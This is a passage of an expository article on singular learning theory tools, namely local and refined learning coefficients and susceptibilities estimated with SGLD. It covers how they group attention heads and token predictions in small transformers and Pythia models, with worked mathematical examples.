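# Susceptibilities and refined learning coefficients: grouping a language model's predictions by their sensitivity to training data

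## What is being grouped, and the loss landscape behind it

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models whose parameters the data do not uniquely determine. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it, and neural networks are the best-known example of such models. Since 2023, a fairly small group of researchers, most of them at an organisation called Timaeus, has used the theory to develop measurements for trained language models. The refined learning coefficient measures how complex one part of a network is on a chosen kind of text. The susceptibility measures how that part responds when a piece of text gets slightly more weight in the data. The susceptibilities of all the parts give each predicted word or symbol a profile of responses, and researchers group predictions with similar profiles.

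A useful grouping of a language model's predictions should separate uses of the same symbol that do different jobs. For example, `*` is a multiplication sign in `3*4`, but it marks emphasis in `*italics*` in markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The model has to predict the same symbol both times, but the reasons for expecting it have almost nothing in common, and sorting predictions by symbol would put the two together. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and found multiplication signs in two clusters and emphasis markers in a third, although their label for one of the multiplication clusters also mentions formatting tokens in mathematical expressions. A useful grouping should also put different symbols together when they do the same job, such as the letters `h`, `u`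 and `y` as variable names in algebra.

Grouping predictions by their response is attractive because it can find categories, such as multiplication signs, that nobody specified in advance. Most research on how language models work internally starts from a task that a person has named, such as matching brackets, and then looks for the parts of the network that carry it out. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who do work of this kind at the University of California, Los Angeles, independently of Timaeus, point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that researchers assemble such accounts by hand, one task and one training checkpoint at a time, and that the results depend on how they choose to intervene on the network. Starting from named tasks also limits researchers to distinctions that somebody has already thought of. When grouping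 by response, they measure first and then look at what the members of each group have in common, hoping to recover the kinds of prediction that the model itself distinguishes. A tidy group might instead reflect the choice of texts or a quirk of the measurement, and much of the work described in later sections is about telling these possibilities apart.

### Tokens, components and models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or blank space. The Pythia models have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Given the text x so far, a network with weights w assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to every possible next token y. The objects being grouped are *tokens in context*, each of which is a next token y together with the text x before it. The two uses of `*` are different tokens in context even though y is the same.

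Each token in context has its own *per-token loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y after x:

ℓ(w) = −log p(y|x, w)

The loss on a token is about 0.1 if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text, written L(w). Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Structural Inference* that a small change to the weights that barely affects L(w) may still raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others. Everything that follows builds on this pattern of rises and falls.

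A *component* is any chosen subset of the weights. The usual choice is an attention head, which carries information from some of the earlier tokens to the current position. Gordon and colleagues used 32 components in Pythia-14M, so each token in context is represented by a list of 32 numbers.

The text comes from the Pile, a large public collection for training language models. Its labelled subsets include code from GitHub, court opinions, patent backgrounds, medical abstracts, arXiv papers, Wikipedia, the emails of the Enron corporation, and machine-generated school mathematics problems. Gordon and colleagues drew 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 subsets, 780,000 in all. Equal shares make the subsets easier to compare, but they also mean that one token in thirteen comes from the mathematics problems, so multiplication signs, exponents and variable names are likely to turn up often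 among the clusters.

Two kinds of model appear throughout this literature. One is a very small transformer with about 3 million weights, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. It has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and has no MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that sit between the attention layers in a standard transformer). This model is useful because people already know a good deal about it. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) sorted its heads by function, using tests such as switching a head off and seeing which predictions get worse, so new measurements can be compared with those results.

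The other kind is the Pythia family of standard transformers, trained on the Pile. Gordon and colleagues worked with sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion weights. Pythia's makers also released checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights taken during training, which let Ji and colleagues follow the 144 components of Pythia-1B (128 heads and 16 MLPs) through 154 stages. These models are more like the systems one would want to understand, but measurements on them are harder to check because nobody has a full map of what their heads do.

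### Counting the weights that do almost as well

Suppose training has stopped at weights w₀, at the bottom of some valley of the loss. How tightly does the loss hold the weights in place there? One answer is to count. Take a small neighbourhood of w₀, allow the loss to exceed its minimum by at most a tolerance ε, and ask what share of the neighbourhood qualifies. Call that share V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the share, and the speed at which it does so is the interesting part:

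V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a local version of a quantity of Watanabe's. (The full law allows an extra factor, a power of −log ε, which the simple cases below don't need.) The larger λ is, the faster good weights become scarce as the tolerance ε shrinks, and the less room there is to move among them.

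It helps to work a few cases by hand, with the minimum at zero each time.

- **Every direction constrained.** Let the loss be w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d², with d weights. The points with loss below ε form a ball of radius √ε, and the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as its radius to the power d. So V(ε) ∝ ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. Each direction contributes one half. Making the valley steeper, say 100w² instead of w², narrows the ball at every tolerance but leaves the exponent alone.
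- **A flat-bottomed direction.** Let the loss be w⁴ with a single weight. Now the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, a loss of w² would let the weight move 0.01 either way, while w⁴ lets it move 0.1.
- **Two weights that can cancel.** Let the loss be (u + v)². Raising u by some amount and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the good weights fill a strip along the line v = −u. The strip has a fixed length and a width proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. There are two weights, but the loss constrains only one combination of them.

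When the loss is a sum of terms in separate directions, as in the first case, their exponents add, but this doesn't hold for products. For example, Lau and colleagues give the loss w₁²w₂⁴, where λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2 + 1/4. This loss is zero along both axes, but close to the minimum almost all the low-loss weights lie near the axis w₂ = 0, where the loss rises only as a fourth power.

Lau and colleagues justify calling λ a measure of complexity by counting bits. Specifying where in the neighbourhood the good weights are takes −log₂ V(ε) bits, and halving an already small tolerance ε adds λ bits. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that a rough description of its weights is enough. They also prove that λ doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as a measure of complexity should not, since rewriting a network in other variables shouldn't make it more or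 less complex.

Classical statistics mostly deals with *regular* models. In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and every small change to the parameters changes the predictions at first order. (Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how steeply the predictions change with the weights, does not vanish in any direction.) The loss is then bowl-shaped around its minimum, λ is d/2, and the number of parameters is a fair measure of complexity. A *singular* model fails at least one of the two conditions. Neural networks are singular in many ways. For example, an attention head multiplies one set of weights (its queries) by another (its keys), so doubling the first and halving the second leaves every prediction unchanged. The two-weight model (u + v) above is a simplified example of the same redundancy.

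In a regular model the exponent is d/2 whatever the data, but in a singular model, as Lau and colleagues note, it depends on the data distribution. If some weights serve only to close brackets, then changing them doesn't affect the loss on text without brackets, so λ is lower on that text. Unlike a parameter count, the LLC therefore carries information about which text constrains which weights.

### From the exponent to an estimate

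For a network with millions of weights nobody can measure V(ε) directly. The way round is to draw random weights near w₀, with a preference for those with low loss, and see how much worse than w₀ they typically are. The draws come from a *localized posterior*, a probability distribution over weights:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

In practice, L here is the average loss on a finite sample of n texts. The first term favours low loss, with a strength set by the inverse temperature nβ. The second term acts as a spring that pulls the draws back to the trained weights, with localization strength γ. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain the parallel with the Boltzmann distribution, in which a physical system visits a state of energy H with probability proportional to exp(−βH). The loss takes the place of the energy, and the spring keeps the sampling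 in a single valley rather than across all possible networks.

The LLC estimator of Lau and colleagues is then nβ times the average loss increase over the draws:

λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L(w) over the draws − L(w₀) )

A short calculation links this to volumes. We ignore the spring, measure the loss from its minimum, and write t for nβ. If the volume of weights with loss below ε scales as ε^λ, then the integral of exp(−tL) over the neighbourhood scales as t^(−λ) for large t. By a standard identity from statistical physics, the average loss is minus the derivative of the logarithm of that integral with respect to t, which is λ/t. Multiplying by t gives λ. For a loss of w², the average is 1/(2t) and the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4t) and the estimate is 1/4, as before.

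The spring does have an effect, which Ji and colleagues work out for bowl-shaped losses. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A direction with curvature much larger than γ/nβ adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate, and one with much smaller curvature adds almost nothing. So for a bowl-shaped loss, the estimate is a soft count of the directions that the loss constrains, with γ/nβ as the threshold. γ is hard to choose because too weak a spring lets the draws drift to weights that no longer behave like the trained network, while too strong a spring holds them so tightly that the loss hardly affects where they go. Ji and colleagues had both problems with Pythia-1B.

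Nearly everyone in this line of work makes the draws with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, or SGLD. At each step, as in ordinary training, the sampler computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of text and moves the weights slightly downhill. It also pulls the weights back towards w₀, more strongly the further away they are, and adds a little random noise to each one. The noise keeps the weights moving around the valley instead of settling, and after a warm-up period the researcher records the loss along the way. Lau and colleagues estimate that a draw takes about as much computation as one step of training, which makes the method practical for large models.

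SGLD sampling can still take a lot of computation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a different way to measure the volume of a valley, partly on the grounds that SGLD estimates need many passes through the data before they settle. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that successive draws resemble one another, so a hundred of them hold less information than a hundred independent ones. They run several separate chains and average the results, which they think helps only partly.

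The estimator can be checked on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear in between. These networks are singular, but their exact learning coefficients are known from theory. Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate on them at sizes up to 100 million weights, and *From Global to Local* (2025) uses the same kind of network as a benchmark for samplers. The exact coefficients of transformers aren't known. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee the values they report, partly because the theory assumes that w₀ is at a local minimum of the loss and there is no clear way to check that it is. They do believe that if one head gets a higher estimate than another, its true coefficient is probably higher too.

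## Refined learning coefficients: how complex a head is on one kind of data

An LLC for a whole language model puts everything the model has learned into one number. In 2024, Wang and colleagues made the measurement more selective by letting only one component's weights vary and choosing which text supplies the loss. The resulting *refined LLC*, published in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures how tightly one kind of text constrains one part of the network.

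### Which weights vary, and on which text

Take a component C and a dataset D. Write v₀ for the trained weights of C, u₀ for all the other trained weights, and L_D for the average loss on D. Now hold u₀ fixed, vary v in a small neighbourhood of v₀, and let V(ε) be the share of that neighbourhood in which

L_D(u₀, v) − L_D(u₀, v₀) < ε

The refined LLC is the exponent λ(C, D) in

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ(C, D)

This is the same count as before, but over fewer weights and with a different loss. An LLC is *weight-refined* when C is one component and D is the ordinary training data, and *data-refined* when C is the whole network and D is some other text. Researchers can also refine both ways at once, for example with one attention head and a collection of computer code.

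Suppose a head has two weights, a and b. Its loss is a² on prose and b² on code, so each kind of data constrains only one weight. On an equal mix, the loss is ½a² + ½b² and λ = 1. On code alone, λ = 1/2 because changing a does not affect the loss.

The refined LLCs of the parts don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole. With the loss (u + v)² from the previous section, λ is 1/2 for the two weights together. Each weight also has λ = 1/2 when we hold the other fixed, so the parts sum to 1. The sum is larger because varying one weight at a time rules out a compensating change in the other. Ji and colleagues found a small gap of this kind in Pythia-1B, where the joint estimate for the eight heads of the first layer was 5.8% below the sum of the eight separate estimates.

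To estimate a refined LLC, one samples from a localized posterior over the weights of C alone:

p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ·L_D(u₀, v) − (γ/2)·‖v − v₀‖² )

The estimate is again nβ times the average rise in L_D over the draws. Wang and colleagues run SGLD as usual but drop the part of each step that would move any other weights. They use text from D both to compute the steps and to average the loss. The whole procedure goes as follows:

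1. Choose a component, usually one attention head.
2. Choose a dataset, such as the training data or a collection of code.
3. Choose a series of checkpoints from the training run.
4. At each checkpoint, sample weights for the component and compute the estimate.
5. Plot the estimates against the training step, which gives one curve per head, and compare the curves.

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 draws with no warm-up, using nβ = 30 and γ = 200. In the bowl-shaped approximation, the threshold γ/nβ is then about 6.7. A direction with that curvature adds 1/4 to the estimate, half as much as a tightly constrained direction.

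### What the sixteen heads do

The first test of the method used the small two-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained for about 50,000 steps on 100 texts per step. Earlier work had divided this training run into five stages. The model first learns which tokens tend to follow which, and then learns longer set phrases. In the third stage it forms *previous-token heads*, which attend to the token just before the current one, and in the fourth it forms *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. In the last stage the model converges.

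To find out whether the curves say anything about what heads do, Wang and colleagues needed a description of each head that didn't rely on the LLC. They got one by *mean ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. For each head they searched 100,000 samples of training text and kept the 1,000 tokens in context whose loss rose most under ablation. A program then compared each of these with four templates, in a fixed order, and stopped at the first that fitted:

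- **Induction pattern.** A sequence recurs within the text, so that after "A B … A" the next token is B.
- **Bracket pattern.** The next token closes something that an earlier token opened. Wang and colleagues call this a Dyck pattern, after a formal language of nested brackets, and they define it broadly. Quotation marks count, and so do "neither … nor" and the question mark that follows "Why".
- **Skip n-gram.** Certain tokens go together across a gap, as in "prevent … from" or "keep … safe".
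- **n-gram.** Certain tokens regularly follow one another directly, as in "Associated Press".

Each head is labelled with the template that fitted most of its tokens. Heads that mainly handle the last three patterns are called *multigram heads*. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so 1:6 in the table means head 6 of the second layer.

| Type | Heads | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token just before the current one |
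| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends almost entirely to the current token; its role is unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram, mainly brackets | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Close brackets, quotation marks and split constructions |
| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Complete set phrases, with or without gaps |

Some of these labels are better supported than others. The bracket template fitted 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. Wang and colleagues also read the tokens that matched no template, and for 0:7 they found many near misses, such as quotation marks that the program couldn't identify as opening or closing. A good fit to the n-gram template is weak evidence, because the template accepts any run of tokens, from the one receiving most attention up to the predicted one, that appears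 at least twice. The labels for induction and previous-token heads have separate support, because earlier work had identified the same four heads from their attention patterns.

### How the curves separate

Early in training, the weight-refined curves of different heads look much alike. They then move apart, and heads of the same type tend to end up with curves that have similar heights and shapes and change direction at similar times. In the second layer, the heads that predict n-grams and skip n-grams finish with higher values than the induction heads and the heads that match brackets.

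This ordering makes sense if the LLC measures how much information the weights hold. An induction head can find where the current token last appeared and copy what came after it, a short rule that works for any token. A head that completes set phrases has to store something about each phrase. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct phrases associated with each multigram head, and the heads with more phrases tended to have higher final values. But there are only eleven such heads, all in one model.

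They also checked whether clustering algorithms would sort the heads the same way without the labels. They represented each head as a list of its estimates at every checkpoint, first on the training data and then on code. Four standard clustering algorithms then grouped these lists, one layer at a time. In the second layer, all four separated the two induction heads from the rest. With more clusters, the multigram heads split into pairs, one of which was the two bracket heads, 1:3 and 1:5. Another split, which separated 1:1 and 1:2 from 1:0 and 1:4, did not match any obvious difference in what the heads do.

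The clusters matched the labels less well in the first layer. With two clusters, the previous-token and current-token heads shared a group with 0:0, a multigram head. With three, either 0:0 or the current-token head split from that group, depending on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because the usual clustering quality scores didn't work well on eight curves, so they could have picked the number that best fit the labels.

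Better evidence comes from three more training runs with different random starting weights. Wang and colleagues assigned the new heads to the clusters they had fitted to the first run, and most were grouped with others of their type. In one run, though, a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token head, and in another the current-token head didn't stand out at all. The models also differed, as two of the four developed only one induction head and one previous-token head instead of two of each.

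Some measurements that take less compute recover part of this. The *Hessian trace* adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions at the trained weights, and *resampling ablation* swaps a head's output for its output on a different text. Both rank the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the refined LLC, so somebody who only wants a final ranking could probably do without SGLD. Over the course of training, however, the Hessian traces were noisier, and somebody reading their curves could plausibly have grouped the induction head 1:6 with the multigram heads. Ablation scores also made 1:6 less distinct, but they showed more clearly that 0:0 is unusual. For much of training, 0:0 scored far above the other first-layer multigram heads, and at step 8,500 it was spreading its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text.

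### What changes on code

Code often repeats the same variable names and syntax, and many set phrases of English are rare in it. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that on code from GitHub the estimates would rise for induction heads and fall for heads specialized in phrases that are uncommon there. They found both changes in the second layer.

The fall is expected from the definition, but the rise is harder to explain. If the trained weights are at a minimum for every part of the training mix, any change to a head that raises the loss on code also raises the loss on the mix, since code is part of it. The exact exponent on code could then be no higher than on the mix. The estimate can still rise because of the curvature threshold. Suppose a direction has curvature 20 on code, nothing else constrains it, and a tenth of the training text is code. Its curvature on the full mix is then only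 2. With the settings above, it adds about 0.12 to the estimate on the mix and 0.38 to the estimate on code. A higher estimate on code may therefore mean that the head's patterns are more frequent there, even if code constrains no additional directions.

The two induction heads had nearly identical values on the ordinary training data at the end of training, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 specializes in the repetitions found in code. To test this, they ablated each head and read the predictions that worsened most. For 1:6, these involved more punctuation and special characters, which fits the prediction, although this evidence rests on reading examples.

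The code curves also suggested that the heads form at different times, since the curve for 1:6 peaked several thousand steps after the one for 1:7. To check this, Wang and colleagues used a standard score for how much a model benefits from earlier text, the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th. When they ablated 1:7, the remaining improvement in the score came when the curve for 1:6 peaked, and when they ablated 1:6, it came when the curve for 1:7 peaked.

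Most other choices of data made less difference. For the whole network, the curves on children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages looked like the original curve shifted up or down. Among the abstracts, mathematics had the highest values, followed by computer science, physics and economics. The turning points moved slightly on some of these datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because they raised a sampler setting, nβ, from 23 to 30. If they are right, a modest change of settings can shift the apparent timing of a stage, so a delay between two curves may come from the sampler settings rather than the model.

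### Using another model as the data

The dataset D doesn't have to be ordinary text. Wang and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn simple set phrases but not those that need heads in different layers to work together. They then measured the two-layer model's loss by how far its predictions were from the one-layer model's. A refined LLC based on this loss roughly measures how much information a head holds about simple phrases.

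At first these curves resembled those on the training data, but began to fall below them around when the previous-token heads formed. Some of the largest relative drops were in heads that had switched to other functions, such as the previous-token heads. The first-layer multigram heads also had some of the largest relative drops, which was surprising because, throughout training, ablating them mainly hurts the prediction of phrases.

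Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads stop storing simple phrases and start supplying information to the multigram heads in the second layer. Several observations support this. At step 8,500, head 0:7 completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, those words were no longer among the tokens it affected most, and it mostly supported bracket matching. Head 0:0 predicted "ago" after "years" at step 8,500. By the end, head 1:0 had taken over that prediction, and 0:0 predicted "ago" only as the end of words like "Santiago".

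They also tested the connection directly by ablating the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to the bracket head 1:5, leaving the rest of the computation unchanged. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, this raised the loss, starting at about the point in training when they expected the heads' roles to change. When the brackets weren't nested, the effect was small by the end of training, so 1:5 apparently relies on the multigram heads only for nesting. Most of the evidence for this hypothesis, which the refined LLC had suggested, came from other tools.

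### Why a low value does not identify a head

The refined learning coefficient indicates how many directions in a head's weights the text constrains strongly enough to affect the estimate, and heads with very different jobs can have the same number. In the second layer, for example, an induction head and a bracket head can both have low values, although the first copies the token that followed the current one earlier in the text and the second tracks which brackets are still open. A head with no effect on the loss would have a coefficient of zero. Since the estimate depends on D, a head can have a low value either because its rule is simple or because the chosen text hardly uses it.

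The shape of a head's curve over training is more informative than its final value. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without following them through training, and even then they named the groups by using ablations, looking at attention patterns and reading examples. In an unfamiliar model, similar curves would suggest that some heads belong together, but researchers would still have to work out what those heads do.

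### Larger models

Refined values for larger models are still scarce. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but only for whole models. It compared the estimates with how far each model could be compressed, for example by storing its weights less precisely, before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher LLCs tended to be less compressible, and for reduced precision the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues treat this relationship as an independent check on the estimates. It supports the estimates for whole models, but doesn't show that the method gives correct values for individual heads.

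Ji and colleagues give component-level values for Pythia-1B on artificial strings of nested brackets, mainly to compare them with a bracket-matching circuit. At positions where a closing bracket comes next, their loss measures how far the altered model's predictions depart from those of the unaltered checkpoint, instead of scoring the actual next token. This loss is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so the checkpoint is always an exact minimum, as the theory requires. The estimate therefore measures how tightly the model's existing predictions constrain a component. Many of those predictions are wrong, since Pythia-1B closes only about 60% of these brackets correctly.

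### No value for a single token

The definition cannot give a value for a single prediction, where D contains just one token in context, because it requires v₀ to have the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. Training finds weights that are a compromise over a great deal of text, so some small change to them would almost always lower the loss on any one token. Near v₀, the loss on that token is then mostly linear. If the loss is g·v with v₀ = 0, its average over the draws is −nβg²/γ, so the estimated complexity is negative and its size depends on how strong the spring is.

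Refined LLCs can therefore sort components by the kind of data that constrains them, but they can't group tokens. To group tokens, Baker and colleagues start with a broad dataset and measure how fast a component's refined LLC changes as one token in context gets slightly more weight.

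## Susceptibilities: how a component responds when a token is given more weight

In physics, the magnetic susceptibility of a material is the rate at which its magnetization changes in response to a weak magnetic field. Baker and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks, with a small change in the data in place of the field and the localized posterior in place of the material. A susceptibility is then the rate at which the posterior average of an *observable* (any number computed from the weights) changes with the data.

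### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Take the training distribution q and a second distribution q′, such as computer code, and mix in a small share δ of the second:

q_δ = (1 − δ)·q + δ·q′

If L′ is the average loss on q′, the average loss on the mixture is

L_δ(w) = L(w) + δ·ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

Now put L_δ in place of L in the localized posterior and leave the spring centred on the trained weights w₀. This multiplies the density at each w by exp(−nβ·δ·ΔL(w)), up to a constant that makes the total 1 again. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for averages over the original posterior, the average of an observable φ over the shifted one is

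⟨φ⟩_δ = ⟨φ·exp(−nβ·δ·ΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβ·δ·ΔL)⟩

At δ = 0, the numerator changes at the rate −nβ⟨φ·ΔL⟩ and the denominator at the rate −nβ⟨ΔL⟩. The quotient rule then gives

d⟨φ⟩_δ/dδ = −nβ·( ⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ )

The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive when the two tend to be high for the same weights. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as this derivative divided by nβ, which removes the factor in front:

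χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Physicists call this result the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. It expresses the response to a shift in terms of the random variation present without the shift.

Suppose, for example, that the posterior contained only two weight settings, A and B, with equal probability. Let φ be 0.1 at A and 0.3 at B, and let ΔL be 0 at A and 0.2 at B. With nβ = 30 and δ = 0.01, the probability of B falls from 0.5 to about 0.485, because B does worse on the added data. The average of φ then falls from 0.2 to 0.197. Dividing this change by δ and by nβ gives −0.01. The covariance of φ and ΔL under the original probabilities is 0.01, and the formula takes its negative, so it gives the same answer without any shift.

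Wang, Donoway and Murfet explain in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) that the shift only reweights the draws. Draws with above-average ΔL lose weight and the others gain it, so the average of φ changes if φ is correlated with ΔL. The same draws from the original posterior can therefore be used for every possible shift, without retraining the network. But the result describes only the neighbourhood of the existing network. It takes separate experiments to find out whether a network trained on the new mix would change in the same way.

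Elliott and Murfet use a simulated magnet to show how such covariances can reveal hidden structure. The magnet is a grid of spins, each pointing up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to align. A wall with a one-site gap divides the grid into two halves. They picked one spin in the left half and computed its covariance with the total magnetization of each half, using 20,000 random configurations with no field applied. At moderate temperatures, the covariance with the left half reached 25 times the covariance with the right half or more, which shows which side of the wall the spin is on. Near the temperature at which the whole grid begins to align, the two covariances became almost equal and no longer revealed the wall. A poor choice of the inverse temperature nβ could plausibly hide structure in a neural network similarly.

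Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, let the data depend on any smooth parameter, so the shift doesn't have to be a mixture. ΔL is then the derivative of the average loss with respect to that parameter. They trained a transformer on 16-by-16 grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. The parameter controls how likely each site is to be occupied, and the observable is the whole model's loss on grids with a given parameter value. The susceptibility was negative for values below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it, so shifting the data towards the middle lowered the average loss at both ends. The susceptibilities shrank towards zero during training, which Hitchcock and colleagues interpret as the model becoming calibrated across the whole range.

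### One component and one token

To study one component C, Baker and colleagues use the rise in the training loss when only the weights of C move:

φ_C(v) = L(u₀, v) − L(u₀, v₀)

As before, v stands for the weights of C and u₀ for all the other trained weights. The average of φ_C over draws of v, multiplied by nβ, is the estimated refined LLC of C on the training data. (Formally, φ_C is defined on all the weights, with a delta function that holds the others at u₀, which is why estimating the covariance takes two sets of draws, one in which only C varies and one in which everything does.)

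The second distribution q′ can be as narrow as a single token in context. Then L′ is just the per-token loss ℓ, and the susceptibility of C to that token is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L)

The average loss L appears here because the extra weight for one token has to come from all the others. Gordon and colleagues compute this number for every component and collect the results in a *susceptibility vector*, which is the response profile they cluster.

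The susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average of the susceptibilities to its tokens, because L′ is the average of ℓ over the dataset and the covariance with an average is the average of the covariances. Over the training distribution, this average is zero. Any small shift in the data gives some tokens more weight and others less, so the per-token values determine the response to every such shift, including those Hitchcock and colleagues study.

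Baker and colleagues checked this relation on the small two-layer transformer, for every attention head and dataset. When measuring whole datasets, they shifted the data only a tenth of the way towards each one, because the trained weights are less likely to be near a minimum for a very different mix. The average per-token value should therefore be ten times the dataset's value. They found a slope of 9.8 and a correlation of 0.96. The relation is exact in theory, so the scatter presumably comes from sampling.

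The size of a susceptibility depends on how far away q′ is, because going only a tenth of the way to q′ gives a tenth of the value. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into comparisons of size across datasets.

The per-token values can also help explain why a head responds unusually to a dataset. On code from GitHub, head 0:1 had a much lower susceptibility than the other heads. Baker and colleagues compared it with 0:0 on about 163,000 tokens and found that spaces contributed most of the negative total for both heads. The mean susceptibility to a space was −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. Across the roughly 43,000 spaces in the sample, this difference accounts for about a third of the gap between the two negative totals. Spaces are also more common in code than in the court opinions and forum posts where 0:1 does not stand out. The per-token values for 0:1 predict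 a dataset susceptibility of −0.040, but the direct measurement was between −0.05 and −0.06, so the agreement for a single head can be fairly rough.

### Expression and suppression

A negative susceptibility means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token by more than average. Baker and colleagues say that the component *expresses* the continuation, because damaging the component makes the token less likely. A positive susceptibility means that such changes tend to lower the loss on the token, or raise it by less than average. They then say that the component *suppresses* the continuation, which it might do by lowering the token's probability directly or by favouring another token.

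The sign of a susceptibility can depend on the token's context. In arXiv papers, the susceptibility of head 0:0 to the token `to` has two separate peaks, a positive one when `to` is an ordinary English word and a negative one when it is part of `\to`, the LaTeX command for an arrow. Under the interpretation above, the head supports predicting `to` in formulas and works against it in prose.

Suppression plausibly occurs in language models. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work on other models, including the discovery of a head in GPT-2 small that inhibits copying. But it is less clear that a positive susceptibility identifies suppression. Other researchers define suppression by a component's direct effect on the model's output scores, and in a preliminary comparison Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between that definition and theirs.

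A susceptibility of zero also doesn't mean that the component has no effect on the token. If it had no effect, ℓ would stay constant while v varied. With all the averages taken over the same draws, the susceptibility would then be Cov(φ_C, L), which is the variance of φ_C and therefore positive. When the component is damaged, the token's loss stays the same while the average loss rises. A moderately positive value may therefore only mean that the component is irrelevant to the token. Baker and colleagues subtract each component's mean over all tokens before analysing the values, but this doesn't help, because the mean is already close to zero in theory. It is safer to read the sign as "more than average" or "less than average" than as "for" or "against".

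### An example with one weight

The following example, which is worked out here and does not come from the papers, makes these distinctions concrete. Let the component have a single weight v with trained value 0, and suppose

L = a·v²/2 and ℓ = g·v + h·v²/2

up to constants that don't affect the covariance. Here a is the curvature of the average loss, g is the slope of the token's loss and h is its curvature. The posterior is then a normal distribution with mean 0 and some variance s². The observable is a·v²/2, so

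χ = −Cov( a·v²/2, g·v + (h − a)·v²/2 )

The slope g drops out, because v² is the same for v and −v, so it has no covariance with v. The variance of v² is 2s⁴ for a normal distribution, which leaves

χ = −a·(h − a)·s⁴/2

With a = 1 and s² = 0.25, this gives the following values, whatever g is:

| Curvature of the token's loss | Susceptibility | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h = 3 | −0.0625 | Moving the weight hurts this prediction more than average |
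| h = 1 | 0 | The token behaves like the average |
| h = 0 | +0.03125 | The token's loss has no curvature in this weight |
| h = −1 | +0.0625 | Moving the weight tends to improve this prediction |

If g is also 0, the third row describes a token that the weight doesn't affect, but its susceptibility is still half that of the last row.

We can also check the case h = 3 by shifting the data. With no spring, a variance of 0.25 corresponds to nβ = 4. Giving the token a share of 0.01 raises the curvature of the loss from 1 to 1.02, so the draws stay closer to zero and the average of φ falls from 0.1250 to about 0.1225. Dividing the change by 0.01 and by 4 gives −0.061, close to the exact derivative of −0.0625. Shifting the data also shows why the slope g doesn't matter. It moves the minimum by an amount proportional to δ, but such a small move raises the loss only in proportion to δ², which contributes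 nothing to the derivative.

With many weights, let H be the matrix of curvatures of L, H′ the matrix of curvatures of ℓ − L, and Σ the covariance matrix of the posterior. The same calculation gives

χ = −½·tr(H Σ H′ Σ)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This agrees with Elliott and Murfet, who derive a general expansion of the covariance for large nβ. Without a spring, Σ is the inverse of H divided by nβ. Substituting this reduces the expression above to −tr(H′H⁻¹)/(2(nβ)²), which is exactly the curvature term in their expansion, with the minus sign from the definition of χ.

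The formula also suggests which directions matter most. With a spring of strength γ, and if H and H′ share the same principal directions, a direction with curvatures μ and μ′ contributes

−½·μμ′ / (nβμ + γ)²

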